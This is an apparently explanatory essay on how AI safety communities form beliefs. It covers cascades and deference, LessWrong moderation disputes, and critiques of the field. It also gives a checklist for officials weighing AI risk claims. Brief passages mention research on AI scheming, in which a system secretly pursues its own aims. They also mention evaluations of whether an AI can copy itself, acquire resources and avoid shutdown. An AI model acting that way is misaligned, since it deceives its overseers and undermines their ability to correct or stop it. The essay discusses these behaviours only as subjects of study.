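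An outsider who sees a thousand readers agree should be only 80 per cent confident in their verdict, because the only evidence behind it is a lead of two. This also makes a cascade easy to break. Suppose the next reader is known to be right nine times in ten, and she disagrees. Her odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the crowd's 4 to 1, so she should trust her own judgment, and the people after her have reason to reconsider.

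Forum voters have more information than these readers because they can read the argument. They can also abstain or explain their votes, and one good explanation can be worth more than many verdicts. The results from Stack Exchange also suggest that earlier votes influence voters less than older studies implied, and that an author's name and a comment's position influence them more. A site can reduce all three influences by hiding names and scores and shuffling comments until a reader has voted. Dev and colleagues suggest hiding such signals or delaying votes, but say researchers still need to test whether this works.

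### Reporting an impression before deferring

Unlike forecasters who shade their reports to look well informed, the third reader copies the crowd because it is twice as likely to be right as she is. But the group then never learns what she thought. She could avoid this by announcing her own verdict and then acting on the crowd's.

Effective altruists use the term *independent impression* for what someone would believe on the evidence and arguments they have considered, before giving weight to the fact that others disagree. The belief they reach after weighing other people's views is their *all-things-considered belief*. Mixing up the two can greatly inflate one person's influence. Suppose a respected researcher puts a risk at 20 per cent, while each of nine colleagues has an independent impression of 5 per cent. The colleagues give her view half the weight, so they all report 12.5 per cent.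 A newcomer who averages the ten reports gets 13.25 per cent, while averaging the ten independent impressions would give 6.5 per cent. The newcomer has unknowingly given the researcher's view 55 per cent of the weight instead of 10 per cent.

If the colleagues reported both numbers, the newcomer could avoid counting the same opinion repeatedly. Reporting both takes more effort and means admitting to an impression that may look foolish beside an expert's. Listeners may also mistake the impression for advice. A doctor with an unusual theory about a disease should tell her colleagues about it, but she should usually prescribe what the evidence and their experience support. People who read the same few writers also don't form fully independent impressions.

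Deference is often sensible. Someone who has spent a weekend on AI risk will probably be more accurate if she adopts the average view of people who have spent years on it. But if she never forms her own impression, she can't tell which new evidence should change that view, and she adds nothing to the average that the next newcomer will rely on. A community therefore needs some members to form their own impressions, even when doing so makes little difference to what they end up believing.

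### When less communication helps

In simulations published in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists can sometimes do better by hearing less from one another. The simulated researchers chose between a familiar method and a new one that was slightly better. They tested whichever they thought was better and shared the results with their neighbours in a network. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher heard from only two others, settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but took longer to do so.

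A simpler example shows why. Suppose an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60 per cent. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and give up on it if fewer than half recover. If they work alone, each has about a one in six chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 60 million. If they pool their results, there is about a 2 per cent chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover and every doctor gives up. Nobody is then using the new treatment, so no further results can correct them. If each doctor hears from only a few others, the group can avoid both problems, because some doctors persist after an unlucky start and the rest eventually learn how well those doctors' patients did.

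The benefit disappears when the question is easier. If each doctor treated 100 patients instead of ten, pooling the results would almost never mislead them. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that sparse networks helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. Zollman later found that stubborn researchers, who keep testing a method after bad results, can also protect a well-connected group, but that a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected learns too slowly.

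LessWrong's present managers relaunched it partly to increase communication. According to *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, an essay posted in May 2026, habryka endorsed a call in 2017 for a single conversation, where members could assume others had read the same work and would answer their objections. A single conversation makes errors easier to correct, but a bad early reception can also put everyone off an idea at once.

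Zollman's result applies only partly, because most evidence about AI arrives regardless of what forum members believe. It fits research programmes best, since nobody learns whether an abandoned approach would have worked. Small groups could develop approaches separately and bring them to the main forum once they have results.

### The dispute between habryka and Alfour

A single conversation also needs rules about tone that all its members can accept. habryka and Alfour debated such rules in public, soon after habryka accused Alfour of trying to get criticism of OpenAI deleted from LessWrong. The criticism was in comments on a post by Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI. One comment was a rewrite of Hilton's post as if it were about the cigarette company Philip Morris.

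Alfour said he had mainly wanted the insults removed. He thought hosts shouldn't treat guests in ways that would have kept them away if they had known in advance, and that if LessWrong wanted OpenAI's staff to leave, it should say so openly. habryka replied that he was glad to have them, and that Hilton himself hadn't wanted the comments taken down. He compared LessWrong to a journal that reviews papers after publication, and deleting criticism to skipping peer review. He thought readers of a post that makes a clearly false claim should be able to find the rebuttal easily. He added that people whose papers a journal rejects may also regret submitting them.

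Alfour and habryka disagreed about what counts as an insult. Before FTX collapsed, habryka had found Bankman-Fried suspicious. Calling him a fraud would have sounded insulting, but habryka thought it would have been correct and that discussing it openly would have helped. Alfour agreed that insults can be accurate, but he thought that someone who wants to say OpenAI is bad should write their own post instead of saying so under an OpenAI employee's account of the company's plans.

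habryka wanted LessWrong to have what he called "epistemic range of motion". He believed that when a community makes some truths unsayable, the taboo spreads to the rest of its thinking. He therefore tolerates clumsy or aggressive comments if he thinks the author would otherwise say nothing, but is relatively harsh on aggression about topics that people can discuss calmly. Alfour found this arbitrary, because dissent often looks like one person being unusually aggressive while everyone else is calm. He had seen moderators act against snark elsewhere on the site, and had concluded that they allowed it here because the target was OpenAI.

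Alfour's complaint is fair, because habryka's test requires a moderator to guess what a commenter would have done if asked to be polite, and nobody else can check the guess. A rule against harsh words would be easier to apply consistently, but it could have removed a true warning about Bankman-Fried. Alfour asked for one page explaining the site's approach, and habryka admitted that he had nothing so centralised. A reader pointed out that LessWrong let some authors delete any comments they disliked from their own posts, yet habryka had treated Alfour's request for deletions as a breach of the site's norms.

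### A ban, and the case against it

In 2025 habryka gave Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's most persistent critics, a three-year ban. Moderators had earlier written in *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads* that he was probably among the five users who drew the most complaints, but had many good qualities. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, habryka wrote that a forum can fail because members protect each other's reputations and publish only praise, or because they sneer at everything without saying exactly what is wrong. He agreed that Achmiz helped to prevent the first failure, but thought he pushed the site towards the second.

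habryka's main argument was about effort. He guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment that prompted it. At that rate, a critic who spends ten minutes on each of six posts creates five hours of work for their authors. The critic can walk away at any point, but an author who stops replying looks as if she has no answer. habryka said Achmiz insisted that authors owed such answers, and criticised those who used the site's tools to keep him off their posts. Some authors, he believed, gave up and never posted again.

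Habryka also thought voting made this worse. By the third or fourth reply in a thread, few people are still reading, and the moderators and a handful of very active members cast nearly all the votes. Their strong votes can make an author think the whole site is against her. But he admitted that he hadn't looked at the voting data and wasn't sure this was what had happened.

*Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, by a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for LessWrong, argues that a forum can't force people to improve their arguments unless commenters point out whatever is wrong, including errors the author considers minor. The friend once asked Achmiz for help with a confusing passage, and responded to his criticisms first with a rewrite and then by further explaining a favourite analogy. A more tactful reader would have given in, but Achmiz pointed out where the analogy failed.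 The friend dropped it, which made the passage less engaging but clear.

The essay criticizes habryka for describing the social effects of Achmiz's comments without saying whether the comments were correct. In one of habryka's examples, an author claimed that his explanation of yeast would enable readers to make cider. Achmiz cited instructions saying that simple methods give poor results. If Achmiz was right, readers who wanted to make cider needed to know. The friend also argued that a site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already exclude Achmiz from their own posts.

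According to the essay, none of the users whose complaints habryka summarised said the critics were wrong. But habryka also complained of commenters who confidently assume that an author meant something she didn't, which is an error as well as bad manners. Excluding Achmiz from individual posts also solved less if he publicly attacked the authors who did it. The essay's argument about how habryka presented his examples is stronger, because readers can't judge whether a dismissal was unfair without knowing whether it was right.

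Neither side counted the contributions that the forum had lost. Gloor argued in the quarrel over Manifest that considerate people may leave a disagreeable community, and those who leave rarely return to explain. People who keep quiet to stay polite are equally hard to count. Strict moderation can also drive members away. In the discussion of *Banning Said Achmiz*, one member called the decision "a critical step backwards" and said this disagreement with the moderators would be their last.

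LessWrong could learn from the ban by comparing the periods before and after it. If habryka is right, authors who had received many of Achmiz's comments should post more often after the ban, compared with similar authors who had received few. If his friend is right, authors should correct their posts in response to comments less often. If both happen, the moderators would have to decide how many corrections they would give up to gain a new contributor.

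### Anonymous voters and machine writers

LessWrong keeps votes secret even from its administrators, except when they investigate serious abuse. A young researcher can therefore vote against a post by someone who may later judge her grant application. But secrecy also hides whether a score comes from only a few people. LessWrong and the EA Forum could publish how concentrated the votes on a comment were without naming the voters. An EA Forum member proposed that at most a third of the votes on either side should count as strong when the site decides how to display a comment. Of three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, only one would then count as strong, and together they would subtract 13 points instead of 24.

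Pseudonyms give critics some of the same protection, and titotal's critique of AI 2027 shows that a pseudonymous writer can get a prestigious forecast corrected. Pseudonyms help less if the critic has to mention a private meeting or a former employer to make the point. Evidence on how often fear of retaliation silences people in these communities is mostly testimony, such as Moskovitz's acknowledgment of a "chilling effect" among grantees. habryka says he encourages his staff to publish their disagreements with his moderation decisions, partly so that nobody feels forced to support him. A forum could survey its members anonymously about what they had decided not to post and whom they feared offending, though this would miss those who had already left.

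Votes can also become uninformative when AI agents do the writing. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with votes and karma like Reddit's, and found that 97.3 per cent of its 6.7 million comments had no upvotes. The length of a contribution was almost uncorrelated with its upvotes (0.06). The number of comments it attracted had a moderate correlation with upvotes (0.32), which the paper attributes to visibility rather than quality. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts. According to the paper, the agents' regular routine prompted them to comment but never explicitly told them to upvote.

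Hardly any readers on Moltbook were judging what they read, so it is weak evidence about forums where people still vote. The more immediate risk for LessWrong may be that language models raise habryka's effort ratio, the time an author needs to answer an objection divided by the time a critic needs to write it. If a model cut the time needed to write a plausible objection from ten minutes to one, and the author still needed fifty minutes to check and answer it, the ratio would rise from 5 to 50. Authors could use models to reply, but someone would still have to check whether the objection was right.

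## Judging how far to trust a community's risk claims

An official reads that many AI researchers fear a catastrophe, then hears from a company that it has the danger under control. She has a week to give her advice and can't repeat the research behind either claim. But she can find out how the researchers and the company reached their views, who has tried to prove them wrong, and what they gain if she believes them.

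### A study from outside

Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues began to study AI safety in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long known its members as a close-knit group at academic and industry events, and wanted to see how the money would affect their influence. The study, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

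It treats several overlapping circles, including effective altruists and scholars of existential risk, as a single *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The researchers examined four ways this community sustains itself: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. They say many people follow a similar path.

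They concluded that the four activities reinforce one another and combine the community's moral convictions with its factual claims. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach officials from several kinds of institution.

For an outsider, the main lesson is that the number of people who agree on an estimate can mislead. Suppose the errors in ten people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same writers and argue on the same forums. Averaging *n* such estimates is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent ones, which comes to 1.8 for ten people and is still less than two for a thousand.

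The study describes the community's culture but doesn't test whether its beliefs are true. It also doesn't compare AI safety with other fields in any depth, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Lung specialists also train their successors and share funders, and they correctly agree that smoking causes cancer.

Ahmed's most specific charge is that the community discourages disclosure. When a philosopher asked her whether it had anything like the rules requiring scientists to declare tobacco funding, she answered that it had the opposite, and that she had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. habryka and OliviaJ, both members of the community, described similar requests, so the charge doesn't rest only on a critic's word.

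Her charge of "manufactured urgency" is harder to assess. She argues that officials who spend time on speculative dangers have less time for problems whose solutions they could test now, and that the feared outcomes might never have happened anyway. Her point about priorities is fair, but a danger that never arrives may still have been worth guarding against. Whether the urgency is justified depends on how fast AI improves, which can't be determined by studying the community's habits.

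Few of the available replies from inside the field address the argument directly. One reader on LessWrong complained only that the study's abstract was hard to read and never reached its main point. Other evidence bears on the charge that everyone thinks alike. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. McLean asked participants to give their own view of the world instead of deferring to others, which is the right way to look for hidden disagreement. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, though, and the publisher, FAR.AI, is itself a safety organisation. In the prize competition that Schukraft ran for Open Philanthropy, most of the winners were less worried than the funder, so at least one of the four activities has rewarded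 dissent.

The critics' own work was also reviewed in an unusual way. The editors of the First Monday issue told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, because earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative about the computing community and the editors wanted a more supportive process. AI safety researchers, whom most academics long dismissed, could give a similar reason for building their own institutions. In both cases, the official should look for a competent reader who didn't already agree.

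### Journals and forums

The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, described what the field has lost by developing outside universities. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia had told him they didn't publish in the usual academic venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, keep rediscovering old methods because they ignore the academic literature.

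A more serious worry is that researchers who study *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, may see more in a model's odd behaviour than is there. One team of researchers compared this work with studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which scientists overinterpreted the animals' behaviour. The team noted that a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors had written most of the papers on scheming. Most of the group already expected very powerful AI soon, which may lead them to read too much into what they observe. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for that reason.

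One argument against journals is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading models have changed. Peer reviewers in computer science are also unpaid, and so many hand the work to ChatGPT that a major conference has published a statement condemning the practice. On LessWrong, an author can get detailed criticism within days. titotal's line-by-line check of the AI 2027 code was more thorough than most journal reviews, although it came after a million people had visited the AI 2027 website.

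The field is also closer to academic review than this debate suggests. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). About 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language.

But those papers mostly don't address the questions that alarm officials. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training were the main topics of 72 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or methods for controlling untrustworthy systems, and only 6 were about strategy and forecasting. The language model gave each paper a single main topic based on its title and abstract, so it would have counted a paper on attacks that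 also tested for scheming only under attacks. Even if the true numbers were several times higher, an official who hears that AI safety is now a peer-reviewed science shouldn't assume that reviewers have examined the forecasts of catastrophe.

Silva found that only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics, and that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that some of the gap arises because the study's definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. Methods also differ. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found that researchers with technical backgrounds rated studies of people as less useful and collaborated less across disciplines.

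Journal editors choose reviewers the author didn't pick, but usually only a few. Anyone can object on a forum, though the people who take part tend to share the author's assumptions. The official will therefore learn more from the strongest objection to a claim, and from what the author changed in response, than from where the claim was published.

### A code for safety evidence

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposed formal rules for this kind of checking. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, but safety researchers have to show that it won't misbehave, even when someone is trying to make it. If a system passes 99.9 per cent of its tests, the 0.1 per cent it fails matter most.

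| Principle | What researchers must do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code and data, or record what they withhold and why |
| Full reporting | Publish failures as well as successes, and declare funding and privileged access |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than their measurements support |
| Independent verification | Have another team try to reproduce or break the central result |
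| Stewardship | Keep versioned, citable copies of data and code |
| Red-teaming | Test the system with planned attacks and report what happened |
| Uncertainty accounting | Keep a list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures |
| Decision relevance | Say what the result does and doesn't imply for decisions |

A reader scores each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it meets the standard, choosing the lower score when in doubt. The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone proposing an early idea mainly has to label it as conjecture, while someone using a claim to justify releasing a system or making a policy must satisfy all eight principles. Researchers may withhold dangerous details if a committee with outside members approves and its members sign a public record of the decision.

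People can satisfy a checklist without doing the work behind it, so Navaie adds seven safeguards. Conferences and funders would audit a random sample of papers and choose by lottery which major claims another team must verify. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed, and keep a public list of reported errors. They would also log everything they withheld, include certain basic facts in every report of an attack on a system, and disclose any access that outsiders lack. The lottery works because a laboratory can't tell which claims to prepare for. If it made 20 claims without doing the work behind them, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of selection, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one was checked.

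In a pilot, Navaie alone coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed residual risk or uncertainty and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the 95 per cent interval for the true share citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. The pilot is too weak to support that, because it covered only checks the papers themselves cited, and other teams usually repeat a study after it is published.

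A separate audit scored eight influential papers, and a second person also scored three of them. None of the eight kept the structured list of uncertainties that the code calls for, so papers seem to admit limitations in prose often but rarely track them. Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero across all groups", but the figures in the paper's table average about 0.6 out of 2. A score of 1 can mean strong internal checks with no outside one, so Navaie's broader point may still hold. The bibliography gives the wrong first names for all four of Ahmed's co-authors. Reviewers often miss mistakes, and the anonymous reviewers Navaie thanks for detailed comments evidently missed these.

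Nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable, and Navaie proposes a series of trials to test this. A laboratory that was alone in adopting the code would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie therefore wants conferences and regulators to require the code, and funders to spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims. Without such help, the paperwork would favour large companies over small teams, including the outsiders whose scrutiny the field most needs.

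### Standards for tests and standards for forecasts

Much of the code suits forecasts well. Forecasters can write down their questions and methods in advance, publish their misses, declare their funding and release their source code. The AI Futures Project did some of this, which allowed titotal to find its errors.

Independent verification is harder to apply to forecasts. A second laboratory can rerun a test on an AI model, but a second forecaster who also arrives at 5 per cent for 2050 hasn't replicated the first forecast, since both may have relied on the same essay. An official who took the top tier of the code literally would have to disregard every estimate of extinction risk, including the reassuring ones, because nobody can verify them.

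The code also calls for "very conservative inference", or treating a system as dangerous until strong evidence shows otherwise. This rule makes sense when deciding whether to release a system. But a forecaster who followed it would raise her probabilities of danger to be safe, and they would no longer be calibrated. If the official then added a margin of safety, she would count the same caution twice. Forecasters should report what they believe and let the decision-maker add the caution.

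Navaie recommends structured expert judgement, a method Roger Cooke developed, where data are scarce. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 2 per cent and another puts it at 20. Their plain average is 11 per cent, but if the first expert had three times the weight, the result would be 6.5 per cent. The method depends on skill at the test questions carrying over to the real one. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates for 2100, so for distant risks the weights could change the combined estimate without improving it.

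### Speakers with something to gain

Almost everyone who makes claims about AI risk has a stake in them. Advocates need attention and donations, and so do their critics, who compete with them for officials' time. Companies that want to avoid regulation gain from saying the risks are low. They can also gain from warnings, which make their products sound powerful and let them present themselves as the responsible developer.

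A group's interests matter because they affect which findings it publishes. Suppose a company would announce a reassuring test result 90 per cent of the time if its system were safe and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. An official who began with even odds should be only 60 per cent confident that the system is safe after hearing the announcement. Suppose the company would also announce an alarming result 20 per cent of the time if the system were dangerous and 2 per cent of the time if it weren't. Starting again from even odds, the official should be about 91 per cent confident that the system is dangerous after an alarming announcement. A campaign group that raises money from alarm has the opposite incentive, so its reassurances are stronger evidence than its warnings.

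One former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, so researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but they describe the kind of selection that outsiders can't see from the published work.

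Laboratories also measure their own progress. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models for the ratings.

A rating model can credit Claude with too much of the work. If Claude led 15 per cent of the work, and the model correctly identified nine-tenths of that but also credited Claude with 15 per cent of the rest, it would report 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26 per cent. But with the same error rates, it would have reported at least 15 per cent in February too, so a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise. The model would have had to start crediting Claude with too much work more often, perhaps because Anthropic changed the model or because the work had become harder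 to classify. The trend is better evidence than the level, provided that the method stayed the same.

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's motives whether the figure is too high or too low. Rapid progress appeals to investors, but it may also lead to regulation, and in June Anthropic had used similar measurements to support its call for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. An outside check would be more useful than guessing at motives. If independent engineers rated a random sample of 200 tasks and found that Claude led 26 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points.

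The June figures show how easily such measurements get reported without their definitions. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline gives the share as more than 90 per cent. Neither headline explains what counts as Claude's code. The share also doesn't measure how fast a team works, because people still have to review what Claude writes, and both outlets report that review has become the bottleneck. If writing code had taken 40 per cent of a team's time and now took none, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

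### Six checks

An official or a journalist can put a warning or a reassurance through the same questions, in this order:

1. What exactly would happen, to whom, by when and under what conditions?
2. How likely does the speaker think it is?
3. How have the speaker's earlier predictions turned out, including the ones nobody mentions?
4. How many of the people who agree reached their view separately?
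5. Who pays the speaker, and what might that have kept out of sight?
6. What finding in the next few years would change the speaker's mind?

The definition comes first because the other questions mean little without it. Money comes late because it shows where to look for bias but not whether a claim is false, and an official who began with money could dismiss nearly everyone.

One claim to try these on comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, in which the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The survey clearly defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so a bloodless AI takeover wouldn't count. The figure also assumes rapid AI progress, so the official needs her own view of how likely that is before she can use it.

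The probability in the claim is a median, which doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Half of them could have said 4 per cent and half 6, or half could have said almost zero and half 10. She should ask which is closer to what they said.

In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, though they still underestimated it. This is some reason to listen to experts about the speed of AI, but there is much less reason to trust their estimates of how many people it will kill.

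She should count the panel as far fewer independent voices than it has members. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, and she would need to ask whether the same is true of the 2026 panel. The superforecasters in that tournament, who had fewer such ties, were far less worried about AI than the experts. Coefficient Giving reportedly provides most of the institute's money. The institute has published very low estimates as well as high ones, so she should worry more about who gets invited than about altered results.

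A median doesn't show what evidence would change it, but the institute surveys its panel repeatedly, so the official can see whether the estimate moves. The 2023 project between sceptics and worried experts identified a useful test: whether evaluators find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they do and the panel's estimate doesn't move, the official should ask what the estimate depends on. Until then, she can cite the 5 per cent as one group's considered judgement about a world of rapid progress. That is enough to justify light precautions such as accident reporting, but for a burdensome restriction she would need evidence that also persuades people outside the group.
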